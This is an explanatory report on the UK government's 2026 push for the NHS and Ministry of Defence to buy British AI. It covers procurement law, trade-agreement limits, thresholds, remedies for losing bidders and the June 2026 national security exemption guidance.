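# The UK push for the NHS and the Ministry of Defence to buy British AI (2026)

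## What ministers announced in March 2026 and how public buying works

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies under legal rules. The Government Commercial Agency (2026), the state's central purchasing body, puts the United Kingdom's procurement spending at more than £400 billion a year. This spending covers everything from ambulances to electricity. In March 2026 Keir Starmer's Labour government said it would direct some of it to British technology firms, especially artificial intelligence (AI) companies, with the National Health Service (NHS) and the Ministry of Defence (MoD) as the first buyers. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and inherited the aim.

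The aim conflicts with the purpose of procurement law, which is to get value for money by making suppliers compete and to honour trade agreements that let foreign firms bid for British public contracts. A buyer who picks a supplier because it is British will usually break the rules. The policy therefore depends on the exceptions, and on whether hospital managers and defence officials are willing to use them.

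### The interview and the lecture

Spencer Livermore, a Treasury minister who worked closely on policy with the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, described the plan to the Guardian shortly before Reeves gave a major speech on the economy. He complained that the British state buys new technology too slowly and is rarely a young firm's first customer. He proposed a "rapid innovation procurement taskforce" outside the traditional procurement system. "We're going to pilot that in defence and in health," he said, according to Eastern Eye's *UK government pushes NHS and defence to buy British AI tech*. The article dates Reeves's speech to 1 July, but she gave it on 17 March. Livermore's reported remarks don't include a budget, a start date or the rules from which the taskforce would be exempt.

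A first contract with a public body gives a start-up revenue and proof that its product works on a real problem, which it can show to the next buyer. *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) rests on this argument. It comes from Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies with investment, computing power and contracts. A grant, by contrast, pays for the research but leaves the firm looking for someone to use the result.

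Officials have reasons to be slow, however, because buying an untried product brings uncertain results and a fair chance of failure. *Procurement innovation in government*, the outline of a study under way at the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, says these risks can put departments off even where the long-term benefits might be large.

Reeves gave the Mais Lecture, a regular platform for chancellors, at Bayes Business School in London. The government published the text as Reeves (2026), in *Mais Lecture 2026*. Its three themes are growth outside London, AI and innovation, and closer ties with the European Union. She discussed procurement under the second, saying she wanted it to be a "launchpad for scale-ups", young firms that are growing fast, and "not a cheque for global incumbents". She said the government would not be "agnostic about where things are made and who makes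 them". It would support British bidders and issue guidance on applying national security exemptions in critical sectors, including AI. These exemptions let a public buyer set aside all or part of procurement law in the interests of national security. The guidance followed in June.

Reeves was vaguer than Livermore about the mechanism. Her passage on procurement did not mention a taskforce and said only that ministers were "exploring new ways" to buy in areas like defence and health. She argued that Britain could not own every layer of AI technology, and she wanted a "sovereign edge" rather than a "sovereign wall", with the state backing firms in fields where the country was already strong, such as AI applications, chip design and cyber security. She denied that her wider economic programme was protectionist. It is hard to see how a government can back British bidders without putting others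 at some disadvantage, and the lecture does not explain how it would.

The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* puts the package the Treasury announced that day at £2.5 billion. It consisted mainly of £500 million for Sovereign AI and £2 billion for quantum technology, including a pledge to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers from the first UK companies to make them at commercial scale. None of the listed items gave the NHS or the MoD, the two buyers Livermore had named, extra money to buy AI, so they would presumably have to pay for it from their existing budgets.

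Reeves did not say what makes a bidder British, and the word has no single legal meaning. A firm may be registered in the UK, or have its owners, its founders or only its staff there. She called Britain the birthplace of DeepMind, Wayve and Arm, but Google owns DeepMind and the Japanese group SoftBank holds most of Arm. A member of the House of Lords raised a similar case in July 2026, according to the official record reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Industry and Services* (2026). An American private equity company had taken over two old British defence firms and formed Ultra Maritime from them, and the press reported that day that the American arms maker Lockheed Martin was buying it. A contract with such a firm might keep jobs in Britain while profits and control went abroad.

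### How a public purchase runs

The main law is the Procurement Act 2023 ("the Act"), in force since 24 February 2025. It binds contracting authorities, which are public bodies such as ministries, councils and NHS trusts. There are a great many of them, and ministers direct only some. Haigh (2026), then the Cabinet Office minister responsible, told two parliamentary committee chairs that central government spends an average of £90 billion a year on procurement. That is less than a quarter of the £400 billion total.

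A purchase begins when the authority writes down what it needs, which is called the requirement. Before the text is final, officials may talk to suppliers about what is possible, a stage called preliminary market engagement. These talks matter a lot for new technology, because a requirement that describes the old system in detail leaves no room for a different kind of product. In a 2025 letter to Baroness Lane-Fox, the science department, DSIT, counted over 1,000 notices on the government's central procurement website inviting such talks. The Institute for Government (2025), a think tank, wanted buyers to start much earlier, by looking at least two years ahead for expiring contracts and asking whether something newer could do the job.

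The authority next publishes a tender notice, telling suppliers what it wants, when bids are due, which conditions they must meet to take part and how it will mark the bids. If the contract's value is above a set threshold and no exemption applies, the purchase is a "covered procurement", and the Act's full rules on competition and transparency apply. Officials can run a single round open to everyone or a competition in several stages, with demonstrations or negotiation and fewer bidders left after each stage.

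Officials first check that each bidder meets the conditions on legal and financial standing and technical ability. They then score the bids against the published criteria and choose the "most advantageous" tender, which need not be the cheapest. In an invented example, an authority gives 50 marks for quality, 40 for price and 10 for social value, meaning benefits beyond the thing bought, such as local jobs. A start-up with the best software might earn 45, 25 and 5, a total of 75. An established supplier with a weaker product, a lower price and a team experienced in writing bids might earn 38, 34 and 8, and win with 80. A real scoring sheet would not ordinarily include marks for being British.

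After scoring, the authority sends each bidder an explanation of its marks, publishes an award notice and waits at least eight working days before signing. During this standstill, a losing bidder can go to court and hold up the contract. Favouritism is unlawful, and it is also risky for the buyer because the losing firm has seen the marks and has a motive to sue.

The rules give public bodies two ways to avoid running a full competition for each purchase. They can place orders under a framework, an agreement with pre-selected suppliers, so that most of the competition happens once, at the start. They can also make a direct award, which gives a contract to a chosen supplier without competition. The Act allows this only on listed grounds, such as extreme urgency or when only one supplier is possible. Separately, the rules on covered procurement do not apply to the exempted contracts listed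 in Schedule 2 to the Act, which includes the national security exemption.

This affects Livermore's promise, because a minister cannot exempt a purchase from the law by handing it to a taskforce. A team inside the MoD buys as the MoD, so it needs an exemption or one of the lawful shortcuts, like any other MoD team. A taskforce can avoid the department's own business cases and approval boards, which may well cause much of the delay.

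### Where small firms drop out

Under the Act, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most £44 million or a balance sheet of at most £38 million, according to the Cabinet Office and HM Treasury's *Small and Medium-Sized Enterprise (SME) Action Plan*. Most AI start-ups are well within those limits.

Some of them never bid. Sovereign AI admits that long forms, complex requirements, short deadlines and expectations "built around more established suppliers" keep start-ups out even when they have technology the government needs. A large contractor has staff who only answer tenders, but a company of twelve probably has to take someone off writing software to fill in the form.

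Others fail the financial tests. Sovereign AI advertises its own scheme as free of minimum turnover, net asset and cash reserve requirements, which suggests that firms face them elsewhere. Such tests have a sound purpose, since a hospital does not want its supplier to go bankrupt halfway through a contract. But a turnover test measures past sales, and a start-up funded by investors can have almost no sales and still have enough cash to cover several years of salaries. The Act already requires such conditions to be proportionate to the contract, and it forbids buyers to demand audited accounts from companies that aren't legally required to produce them. Where excessive tests survive, buyers' habits are therefore partly to blame, and a new exemption would do little to change those habits.

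The lack of a track record is a harder obstacle to overcome. Buyers reasonably ask for evidence of similar work, and a firm looking for its first public customer has none. The firm can offer a free trial, but this can backfire. In the Connected Places Catapult's *Transforming UK public procurement in the post-Brexit era*, a contributor with experience at Transport for London describes how a start-up builds a proof of concept at its own expense, the public body then runs a full tender, and by that time the large incumbents usually have the advantage. Transport for London responded by combining the research phase and the commercial contract in one competition, so that it could award the contract directly to a firm whose idea had worked. This reform stays within the rules and addresses the problem Livermore described.

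Frameworks help suppliers that are already on them, and a company that misses the application window may wait years for the next one. In *Tech vendor considerations as UK public sector spend continues to rapidly increase*, the law firm Burges Salmon tells technology companies that applying is a strategic decision because of the time and money it takes. It also warns that companies used to selling on their own terms will have to think about the risk.

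Cash flow can also be a problem for suppliers, because public bodies generally pay after the work is done and the supplier has to cover wages until the invoice is paid. Sovereign AI offers upfront payments where "genuine cash-flow constraints" would otherwise keep a smaller company out, which suggests the problem is not rare.

A firm can pass all of these points and still fail to make a sale in the NHS. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned the health minister Preet Kaur Gill about this on 7 July 2026 (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). Lord Booth told Gill that NHS trusts can often afford to pilot an innovation but have much less money to adopt it afterwards. Gill agreed that the NHS was "clearly struggling" to scale up pilots, and added that trusts repeat one another's assessments of the same product. Faster procurement alone would not solve the funding problem, because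 a trust with no budget for a product still could not buy it.

On the same July day, a peer put the SME share of central government contracts at a flat 16%, compared with 33% of local government spending, and the minister replying did not dispute this, according to Westminster Brief. The figures cover all trades, so they are only a rough guide to AI, but they suggest that small suppliers find it harder to sell to central departments than to local councils.

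### What became of the taskforce

On the day of the Mais Lecture, a member of the Lords asked the government how far procurement frameworks allowed the NHS and the MoD to support AI from UK-based companies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the reply of 31 March, in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that the department had made no formal assessment. Ministers had therefore announced a way round the procurement system before the department responsible for AI had formally assessed how much of the trouble came from that system. Livermore's diagnosis may still have been right, but an assessment would have helped to separate legal obstacles from those in forms, budgets and temperament. The distinction matters because a body outside the usual process can do much about only some of them.

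Lloyd did not mention a taskforce, but she did report that a ministerial working group from DSIT, the Department of Health and Social Care and the MoD was looking at the matter. The last two departments cover the sectors Livermore had chosen for his pilot. She also pointed to the Commercial Innovation Hub, which advises public buyers. According to the UK government's *Commercial Innovation Hub* (2025), it is meant to help them use the "full flexibility" of the Act. The Hub therefore works inside the traditional system, whereas Livermore had wanted something outside it.

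Ministers do not appear to have set up the rapid innovation procurement taskforce under its promised name by early December 2026. The clearest sign is the government's June review of its first year of work on the technology sector. Under procurement, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) includes a network of "Innovation Champions", a competition to find AI that helps with planning decisions, a purchase designed to back UK-based education technology companies and 11 research challenges tied to procurement, but not the taskforce.

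Two other bodies could be mistaken for it. The MoD's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes as having "authority to move quickly", is the closest in purpose, but it serves only the armed forces. The AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former science minister, dates from July and answers to the prime minister. Markson (2026) writes in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that its job is to transform public services and unlock growth, a much wider brief than buying from young firms. The closest thing to a joint pilot in defence and health is the Sovereign AI procurement scheme, which opened in August with up to £100 million and a challenge for each sector. It pays for research and testing, but a firm that does well still has to sell its finished product afterwards.

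### Main events to December 2026

- 17 March: Reeves gives the Mais Lecture.
- 26 March: the government announces procurement reforms, with national security and growth among the stated aims.
- 31 March: Lloyd tells the Lords that DSIT has made no formal assessment.
- April: the MoD opens a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the work of a Washington think tank.
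- 26 May: the press reports a letter in which Reeves urges cabinet ministers to put British firms first in shipbuilding, steel, energy and AI contracts; one account is London Loves Business' *Government under pressure to keep defence and energy deals in UK* (2026).
- 19 June: the government issues its guidance on the national security exemption and says it has awarded £5 billion in contracts to British firms since March, in the UK government's *Government procurement to prioritise national security*. The MoD's AI taskforce also dates from this month.
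- July: Burnham replaces Starmer. On 21 July he promises to use "public procurement to back British industry", words that Haigh later quotes to the committees.
- 24 July: Vallance becomes chair of the AI Taskforce. His old department, DSIT, is by now "disbanded", in the words of Computer Weekly, and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is at work by August.
- 5 August: the government publishes new rules on social value in central government contracts, to take effect on 1 January 2027.
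- 12 August: the Government Commercial Agency's *Innovation Marketplace* (2026) invites suppliers' views on a planned new route for buying innovative products.
- 31 August: the Sovereign AI competitions open, with the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.
- 2 December: the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, names the scheme's first two winners, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

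## When the law lets a public buyer prefer a British firm

For a purchase worth more than about £112,500 before tax, a government department or NHS trust may not normally choose a firm because it is British. Below that value, it has wide freedom to prefer British firms. At any value, it may turn away firms from countries that have no procurement agreement with the UK, but this seldom helps a British AI company much, because its American and European rivals come from countries that have one. The MoD is freer than other buyers to prefer British firms, because the agreements exclude most military purchases.

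### The duty to treat bidders alike

Section 12 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires buyers in a covered procurement to have regard to the objectives of value for money, public benefit, openness about their decisions, and integrity. This gives some support to a minister who wants to favour British firms, because new jobs and a stronger domestic industry are arguably public benefits. But the same section imposes a stricter duty to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance* on the objectives also distinguishes between what buyers must do and what they need only have regard to.

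Size is one difference between suppliers that can matter, because buyers must consider the barriers that SMEs face. An NHS trust may shorten its forms to help small firms, but it must give a small French firm the same short form.

Section 90 of the Act bars a contracting authority from discriminating against a treaty state supplier, meaning one entitled to equal treatment because a trade agreement with the UK covers the purchase. The buyer discriminates if it treats such a firm less favourably than it would treat a UK supplier, or a supplier from another treaty state, in materially the same circumstances. This applies only if the reason is the firm's link with its own country or its lack of a link with Britain. A buyer can still reject an American company for a poor product or a high price.

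The duty also covers where a product comes from, whoever sells it. The Cabinet Office says this explicitly in its *Guidance* on treaty state suppliers. This matters a lot for AI because many British start-ups build their products on American models. If an agreement covers the purchase, a hospital may not give a Manchester company a lower score because its software uses an American model. At least under the ordinary rules, then, public buyers can't lawfully use a policy of buying British AI to avoid American AI.

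### Which purchases the agreements protect

The most important agreement is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), whose members open listed public contracts to one another's suppliers. The *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019) requires each member to give the others' goods, services and suppliers treatment "no less favourable" than it gives its own. It also bans "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as a minimum share of domestic content. The agreement does not cover grants, loans or investments in companies, so the state can fund a British start-up much more freely than it can buy from one.

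The GPA protects a bidder only if the buyer, the thing bought and the value are all covered by each member's lists. The Cabinet Office's *The United Kingdom’s Revised Coverage Schedule to the Agreement on Government Procurement* (2021) includes NHS trusts and NHS foundation trusts among the central government buyers open to companies from the United States, Canada, Japan and other members. The services it lists include "Computer and related services" but not health care, so a contract for a clinic's software can fall under different rules from a contract to run the clinic.

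Access also varies by country. In its 2021 schedule, the UK withholds purchases by councils, universities, police authorities and other "sub-central" bodies from American suppliers until the US opens its own market further. The policy starts with the NHS, but a hospital may have less freedom than a council to turn away an American AI company, unless another agreement protects the company's access to council contracts.

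The MoD, by contrast, has wide freedom to prefer British firms. For defence purchases the schedule opens only listed "non-sensitive and non-warlike" goods. The list includes furniture, paper and umbrellas but omits computers ("automatic data-processing machines"). According to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* on treaty state suppliers, most categories of defence and security contract fall outside the trade agreements. For those contracts the MoD may disregard every supplier from outside the UK, the Crown Dependencies and the British Overseas Territories, and may apply the same limit to subcontractors. It has to check the agreements for the one remaining category and for its ordinary contracts. The MoD could therefore probably exclude foreign suppliers when buying an AI system for finding targets, but it might not be able to when buying software that answers payroll questions.

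The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, signed in December 2020, gives the EU further protection. Its title on *Public Procurement* incorporates the main GPA rules and coverage lists. Article 288 also bars the UK from adopting measures that discriminate against EU suppliers established in Britain. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins' *UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, this applies to "all procurements", so it covers contracts too small for the GPA. There are exceptions for NHS clinical services and for national security.

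*UK public procurement*, a June 2026 guide by the law firm TLT, lists the EU's members and more than 50 other countries and territories as treaty states. They include the United States, India, Japan, Israel, South Korea and Hong Kong, but not China, Russia or Brazil.

### The thresholds in 2026 and the freedom below them

The Cabinet Office revises the thresholds every two years to keep them in line with the GPA. It set the current ones in *PPN 023* (2025), a Procurement Policy Note, which instructs public bodies on how to apply procurement policy. These thresholds apply to purchases that began on or after 1 January 2026.

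| Buyer and contract | Threshold, including VAT |
|---|---|
| Government department, goods or services | £135,018 |
| NHS trust or foundation trust, goods or services | £135,018 |
| MoD, ordinary goods or services | £135,018 |
| MoD, most defence and security contracts | £415,440 |
| Council, university or other sub-central body | £207,720 |

The NHS threshold is about £112,515 before VAT at 20%, according to *New financial thresholds from 1 January 2026* by the university purchasing consortium LUPC. Buyers have to count the whole expected value of the contract, including any options to extend it. If a tool costs a trust £30,000 a year before VAT, a three-year contract totals £90,000 and stays below the threshold, but a four-year contract totals £120,000 and falls under the full rules. Very little important hospital software will be cheap enough to stay below the threshold.

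When a purchase stays below the threshold, the buyer can do much of what ministers want. It can award the contract without competition, ask only suppliers it already knows for quotes, or restrict the contest to SMEs, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Below-Threshold Contracts* (2026). For goods and services, it also can't run a separate first stage to exclude firms by turnover or experience, so a start-up without a track record at least gets its bid read. Section 90 still applies, but only where an agreement covers purchases this small, and few do.

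A buyer can also reserve a competition for suppliers based in the UK, or in a single county or London borough. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 005* (2025) sets out the method for departments, their agencies and similar bodies. Other contracting authorities, such as NHS trusts, may adopt the same principles. The buyer must record its reasons, and it should not reserve a competition where goods are going to Northern Ireland and EU suppliers might be interested.

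Reserving a contract for UK-based firms takes more work than leaving it unreserved. Under *PPN 005*, buyers who reserve a contract should still make those firms compete, because the Cabinet Office does not think a direct award would give value for money. Buyers who do not reserve the contract may award it directly if they can justify the price, so a trust that wants to try a particular start-up's product for £90,000 can buy it without a competition.

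If the trial succeeds and the trust wants to buy more, it will usually have to hold a full competition for the larger contract, which the start-up may lose. The trust may not split a large purchase into small ones to stay under the threshold. If enlarging the existing contract would take its value over the threshold, the Act's restrictions on modifying public contracts apply.

### Four meanings of "British firm"

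A buyer who may reserve a contract still has to decide which firms count as British. Registration at Companies House is the easiest test but also the weakest. Make UK, the manufacturers' trade body, complains in its *Briefing* (2026) that this test doesn't distinguish companies that invest heavily in Britain from those with "only a limited operational presence". It gives an example from the MoD's clothing supply programme, in which a textiles company in Northern Ireland won contracts worth about £77 million for combat garments and the work then went to weavers in China. An AI company could do something similar by keeping a sales office in London and its engineers abroad.

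Ownership is closer to what many people mean by "British", but it is the test the law most clearly restricts. The GPA forbids buyers from treating one locally established supplier worse than another because of its "degree of foreign affiliation or ownership". Even below the thresholds, *PPN 005* tells buyers to define location by where a firm operates and "not by location of corporate ownership". The Act defines a United Kingdom supplier as one "established in, or controlled or mainly funded from" the UK, a Crown Dependency or an Overseas Territory. A company based abroad but controlled from Britain can therefore qualify, and foreign ownership does not exclude a company established in Britain.

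These rules do not include where a company was founded as a criterion. It comes up in speeches, as when Reeves called Britain the birthplace of DeepMind, but a buyer would have no legal basis for awarding DeepMind a contract for that reason.

The only meaning of "British" that a buyer can use for small contracts is that the firm works in the UK. Under *PPN 005*, a supplier needs a registered office, factory or other permanent base in the area from which it has run "meaningful business operations" for at least 12 months. The 12-month rule is partly meant to deter firms from opening "phantom" offices. It could also exclude a start-up that two British graduates founded less than a year ago, while Google's London operation would pass easily. For contracts above the thresholds, a buyer can't make even this test a condition of bidding, but it can give marks for local jobs as part of social value.

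Ministers have not been much more precise than the law about what counts as a British firm. In March 2026 an MP asked how many of the science department's AI agreements were with companies headquartered in the UK. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic, and said that all had a "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). These agreements were memorandums of understanding rather than purchases, but by that standard nearly every large AI company would count as British, and a policy that used it would do little for the start-ups Livermore had in mind.

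Make UK would prefer to define a British firm by its employment, research, tax and intellectual property in Britain. It mentions a suggestion to rate foreign companies bronze, silver or gold for their investment in the UK. Such a scheme would reward real activity in the country over a registered address, but using it to score bids above the threshold would conflict with the GPA's ban on offsets.

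### The UK arm of a foreign company

The British subsidiary of a foreign group, such as Microsoft or Siemens, is established in the UK, and a buyer generally has to treat it like any other British company. If the parent is from the EU, Article 288 gives the subsidiary similar protection even for small contracts.

The law is less settled when the parent company comes from a country with no agreement. On one reading, a Chinese company could register a subsidiary in Britain, bid in its name and claim the rights of a UK supplier. TLT thinks this would be "an odd result" and sees a good chance that a court would reject the tactic, but it knows of no case on the point. The Cabinet Office's advice on UK suppliers under Russian or Belarusian control was only to look at the circumstances and take legal advice. A buyer worried about such a company would do better to rely on a separate power to exclude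 suppliers that threaten national security. The buyer must assess the supplier individually and give it a chance to respond, and some buyers also need a minister's approval.

### An NHS trust buys a triage tool

Suppose an NHS trust wants an AI tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests how urgently each needs to see a doctor. It expects to pay £3 million over five years. The four bidders are a start-up in Leeds, the British subsidiary of a German group, an American company bidding from Boston, and a company from Brazil.

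The value is more than 20 times the threshold, and the trust has no ground for an exemption, so this is a covered procurement. The trust is buying software and computer services, which the GPA covers, and its own staff will do the clinical work. The GPA protects a foreign service provider only if the provider's own country has opened the same kind of service, so the trust's lawyers would have to check this for the American bid. The trust may treat the bidders as follows.

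| Bidder | Status | May the trust exclude it for its nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds start-up | UK supplier | No |
| British subsidiary of the German group | Established in the UK, with EU protection as well | No |
| American company | Treaty state supplier under the GPA | No |
| Brazilian company | No protection, unless its product comes from a treaty state | Yes |

The trust may disregard the Brazilian company's tender under section 19 of the Act if the competition is a single open round, or keep the company out under section 20 if it has several stages. It may also refuse a bidder that plans to subcontract work to a company without treaty rights. But the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* on treaty state suppliers advises buyers to "think carefully" first, because fewer bidders usually means less value for money. The trust would also need to check that the Brazilian company wasn't offering,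 say, an American product.

Suppose the trust marks the bids out of 100. The Brazilian company gets 81, the American company 78, the Leeds start-up 74 and the German subsidiary 71. If the trust has excluded the Brazilian company, it has lost its best offer and the contract goes to the American company. To choose the Leeds start-up, it would have to set aside the American bid too, which section 90 forbids.

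The trust could lawfully have helped the start-up earlier, through talks, a more open requirement or lighter financial tests. It could probably also have required the supplier to keep patient data in the UK, if it had a real reason and applied the rule to every bidder. All of these options are open to foreign start-ups too. If the trust wrote a requirement that only the Leeds company could meet, the other bidders would have good reason to suspect that it had chosen the winner in advance.

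### What a losing bidder can do

A UK or treaty state supplier can sue in the civil courts if it has lost money, or risks losing it, because a buyer broke the Act. If the trust gives the contract to the Leeds start-up after all and publishes its award notice on Monday 1 March 2027, the minimum standstill runs to the end of Wednesday 10 March. A bidder must bring most claims within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, the facts behind its complaint, which here means by 30 March. A court can extend this limit for a good reason, but not beyond three months.

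If the American company starts its claim by 10 March and the trust receives notice of it by then, the trust must not sign the contract. This automatic suspension lasts until the court lifts it or the case ends. A company that sues on 20 March is still in time, but it gets no automatic suspension, and the trust may already have signed.

The 30 days can also start much earlier. If the tender notice itself limited the contract to British companies, the American company would know of the breach when it read the notice, and could lose its claim by waiting for the result.

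Before the contract is signed, a court can cancel the award decision, order the trust to act, for example by marking the bids again, or award damages. After signing, the usual remedy is damages, and the court can set the contract aside only in limited cases, broadly where the trust's conduct denied the bidder a proper chance to sue in time.

A buyer can ask the court to lift the suspension. The court then weighs the public interest in lawful awards against the harm of delay, and considers whether damages would be enough to compensate the challenger. The law firm CMS reports that judges lifted suspensions in two cases at the start of 2026, one of them over a contract for the Welsh Blood Service. But even a short suspension can hurt a small firm that has won a contract, because it delays the first payment.

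The American company might also be unable to challenge the award. The GPA obliges its members to let suppliers challenge awards, but the UK's 2021 schedule withholds this right from American, Japanese, Korean and Australian companies when they contest an award to an SME from another member. Under section 89 of the Act, a firm counts as a treaty state supplier only to the extent that an agreement benefits it in the purchase being carried out or challenged. The trust could therefore argue that the American company has no claim against an award to a small British firm. This argument appears to be untested, and TLT says without qualification that treaty state suppliers have the same remedies as British ones. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not stop the German subsidiary from suing.

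The Cabinet Office schedule attributes the restriction to these countries' "discriminatory measures in favour of certain domestic small and minority businesses". Britain was objecting in 2021 to a kind of preference that its own ministers now find attractive. The United States can reserve contracts for its small businesses because it excluded those contracts when it negotiated its GPA commitments. Britain has no equally broad exception for its start-ups.

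The Brazilian company can't use these remedies. It can complain to the trust or to the government's Procurement Review Unit. It can also seek judicial review, a general challenge to the lawfulness of a public decision, but TLT considers that harder to win.

### The answer in the Commons

Chris Ward, then the Cabinet Office minister responsible for procurement, explained the policy to MPs on 22 April 2026 in answer to an urgent question from Leigh Ingham, a Labour MP (Parallel Parliament, *Government Procurement Strategy*, 2026). Ward said that the government wanted to use its buying power "within international law and international regulations" to do more for British industry. He said it had "not jumped to legislation" and would use guidance and the national security exemptions already in the Act.

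Later in the debate, Ward conceded that the new guidance would bind government departments but not the wider public sector, because ministers lack the power to direct other bodies "through mere guidance". Hospitals could therefore choose whether to follow it. Binding them would require an Act of Parliament, which Ward hoped to see in a future session. When an MP asked about Palantir, the American data company, Ward replied that its contracts were matters for the NHS and the MoD.

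No MP asked Ward how a preference for British firms could comply with section 90 or the GPA. The Conservative spokesman, Mike Wood, came closest when he asked whether the EU's own "Buy European" plans were a protectionist barrier, and Ward answered that they did not conflict with Britain's international agreements. Most of the other MPs wanted the policy to extend to bricks, buses, pottery or food.

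Six days later, Reeves made a stronger claim, telling MPs that "we have already changed the rules" on steel, shipbuilding, energy infrastructure and AI (Westminster Brief, *Government Procurement*, 2026). Ward's account was more accurate, because the Act had not changed and the guidance on using its exemptions did not appear until 19 June.

No trading partner appears to have objected publicly by early December 2026, perhaps only because there is little to object to yet. Foreign governments tend to complain about contracts their companies have lost, and guidance that repeats Britain's treaty obligations gives them no obvious grounds for complaint. The EU could raise objections at the regular meetings of a committee set up under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement. The *Minutes for the fifth Trade Specialised Committee on Public Procurement* (2025) record that British officials presented the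 Act there in October 2025, but that was five months before the Mais Lecture.

Lawyers and business groups have mostly warned about the policy's limits. TLT points out that buyers must treat protected suppliers equally "regardless of any public or political pressure". It has rarely seen a buyer exclude firms for coming from a country without an agreement, although clients increasingly ask about it. Make UK supports the government's approach but does not want it to shut out international suppliers. The government's own lawyers seem similarly cautious. According to the *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), the June document on national security, section 90 still binds a buyer even when a contract is exempt from the Act's rules on covered procurement, and trade agreements may well cover most of the purchases ministers have in mind.

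## The national security exemption and the 2026 guidance on AI

In 2026 ministers relied on the national security exemption more than on any other exception in procurement law. The exemption, a single sentence in paragraph 25 of Schedule 2 to the *Procurement Act 2023*, frees a contract from all or part of the Act if the buyer decides that national security calls for it. A buyer who uses it can skip the tender notice, the competition and the award notice. The Act does not define national security, and any contracting authority may use the exemption, including a hospital or a council. Earlier law contained similar exemptions, but in 2026 ministers began to press departments to use this one for AI.

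### How AI joined steel and ships

On 26 March 2026, nine days after the Mais Lecture, the Cabinet Office named shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure as critical to national security. In the announcement, *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*, ministers promised guidance "prioritising contracts for British business where necessary to protect our national security". Departments must use British steel or justify buying it abroad. The announcement set no comparable rule for AI and gave no separate reason for including it.

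The *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* gave the reason in June. It describes AI as a "dual-use" technology, with civilian and military uses, and argues that Britain can't guarantee the access it needs for national security without enough control over the hardware, software and networks that AI runs on. This is a good argument for caring about data centres, but it is less clear how it applies to something like a chatbot for a benefits office.

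In late May, before the guidance was ready, the press reported a letter from Reeves to cabinet ministers, co-signed by Chris Ward at the Cabinet Office. According to Wingate's *Reeves tells ministers to award contracts in four key industries*, she found it "disappointing" that too many contracts were still not supporting British firms and jobs. Treasury and Cabinet Office officials would watch contracts in the four sectors and could intervene in departments' decisions. The deals that had reportedly frustrated her included a £200 million order for naval support vessels that went to the Dutch shipbuilder Damen and a £9 million refit of a polar research ship in Denmark. She was also uneasy about Chinese wind turbines in the North Sea. None of the cases in Wingate's report involved AI.

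The Cabinet Office issued PPN 025 and the longer guidance on 19 June, with immediate effect. They cover the following purchases.

| Sector | Purchases covered | Sector lead in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | £10 million or more, or over 500 tonnes of steel | Department for Business and Trade |
| Shipbuilding | Over £1 million | National Shipbuilding Office, part of the MoD |
| AI | £5 million or more, in three categories | DSIT |
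| Energy infrastructure | Electrical equipment and generation, with no minimum value | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |

### What departments have to do

The UK Government's *PPN 025* (2026) sets out three actions for departments. They should identify which of their planned purchases in the four sectors matter to national security. They should talk early to the sector lead, the team that coordinates purchases in that sector across central government. They should then use the national security exemption "where appropriate and justified". Dunton's *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (2026) describes these as requirements and instructions, although the note uses the word "should".

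An AI purchase counts if it is worth at least £5 million and falls into one of these categories:

- AI hardware, meaning the chips, data centres, networks, power and cooling that train and run AI.
- AI in critical national infrastructure, meaning essential services such as energy, water, transport, finance and health, where a failure could cause serious harm.
- AI that handles sensitive or personal information, such as health, financial or biometric records.

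If only part of a larger contract is AI of this kind, that part must itself be worth £5 million. Departments have to add up spending over the contract's whole expected life, including usage-based charges. A department that pays £90,000 a month to run a model on people's tax records would spend £5.4 million over five years, so the purchase would count.

The £5 million trigger does little for the young firms Livermore had in mind, because a start-up's first public contract will rarely be that large. The exemption has no minimum value, so a department may use it for a smaller AI contract, but the note does not encourage this.

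The sector lead advises on the market, weak points in supply and the government's wider aims. Elizabeth Williams, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, sees the lead mainly as a facilitator and points out that the buyer decides whether to use the exemption. But the Treasury has made the lead's advice hard to ignore. On 19 June, David Fairbrother, a Treasury official, wrote to accounting officers, the senior officials who answer to Parliament for their departments' spending. In the letter, HM Treasury's *Protection of the UK’s national security through public procurement* (2026), he warned that a purchase against the sector lead's advice is likely to be "novel, contentious and repercussive" and therefore to need Treasury consent. A department in a hurry might follow the advice simply to avoid having to seek that consent.

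### Who leads on AI now

Burnham abolished DSIT about a month after the note named it as the sector lead for AI. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that Narayan became minister of state for AI and attends cabinet. He works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

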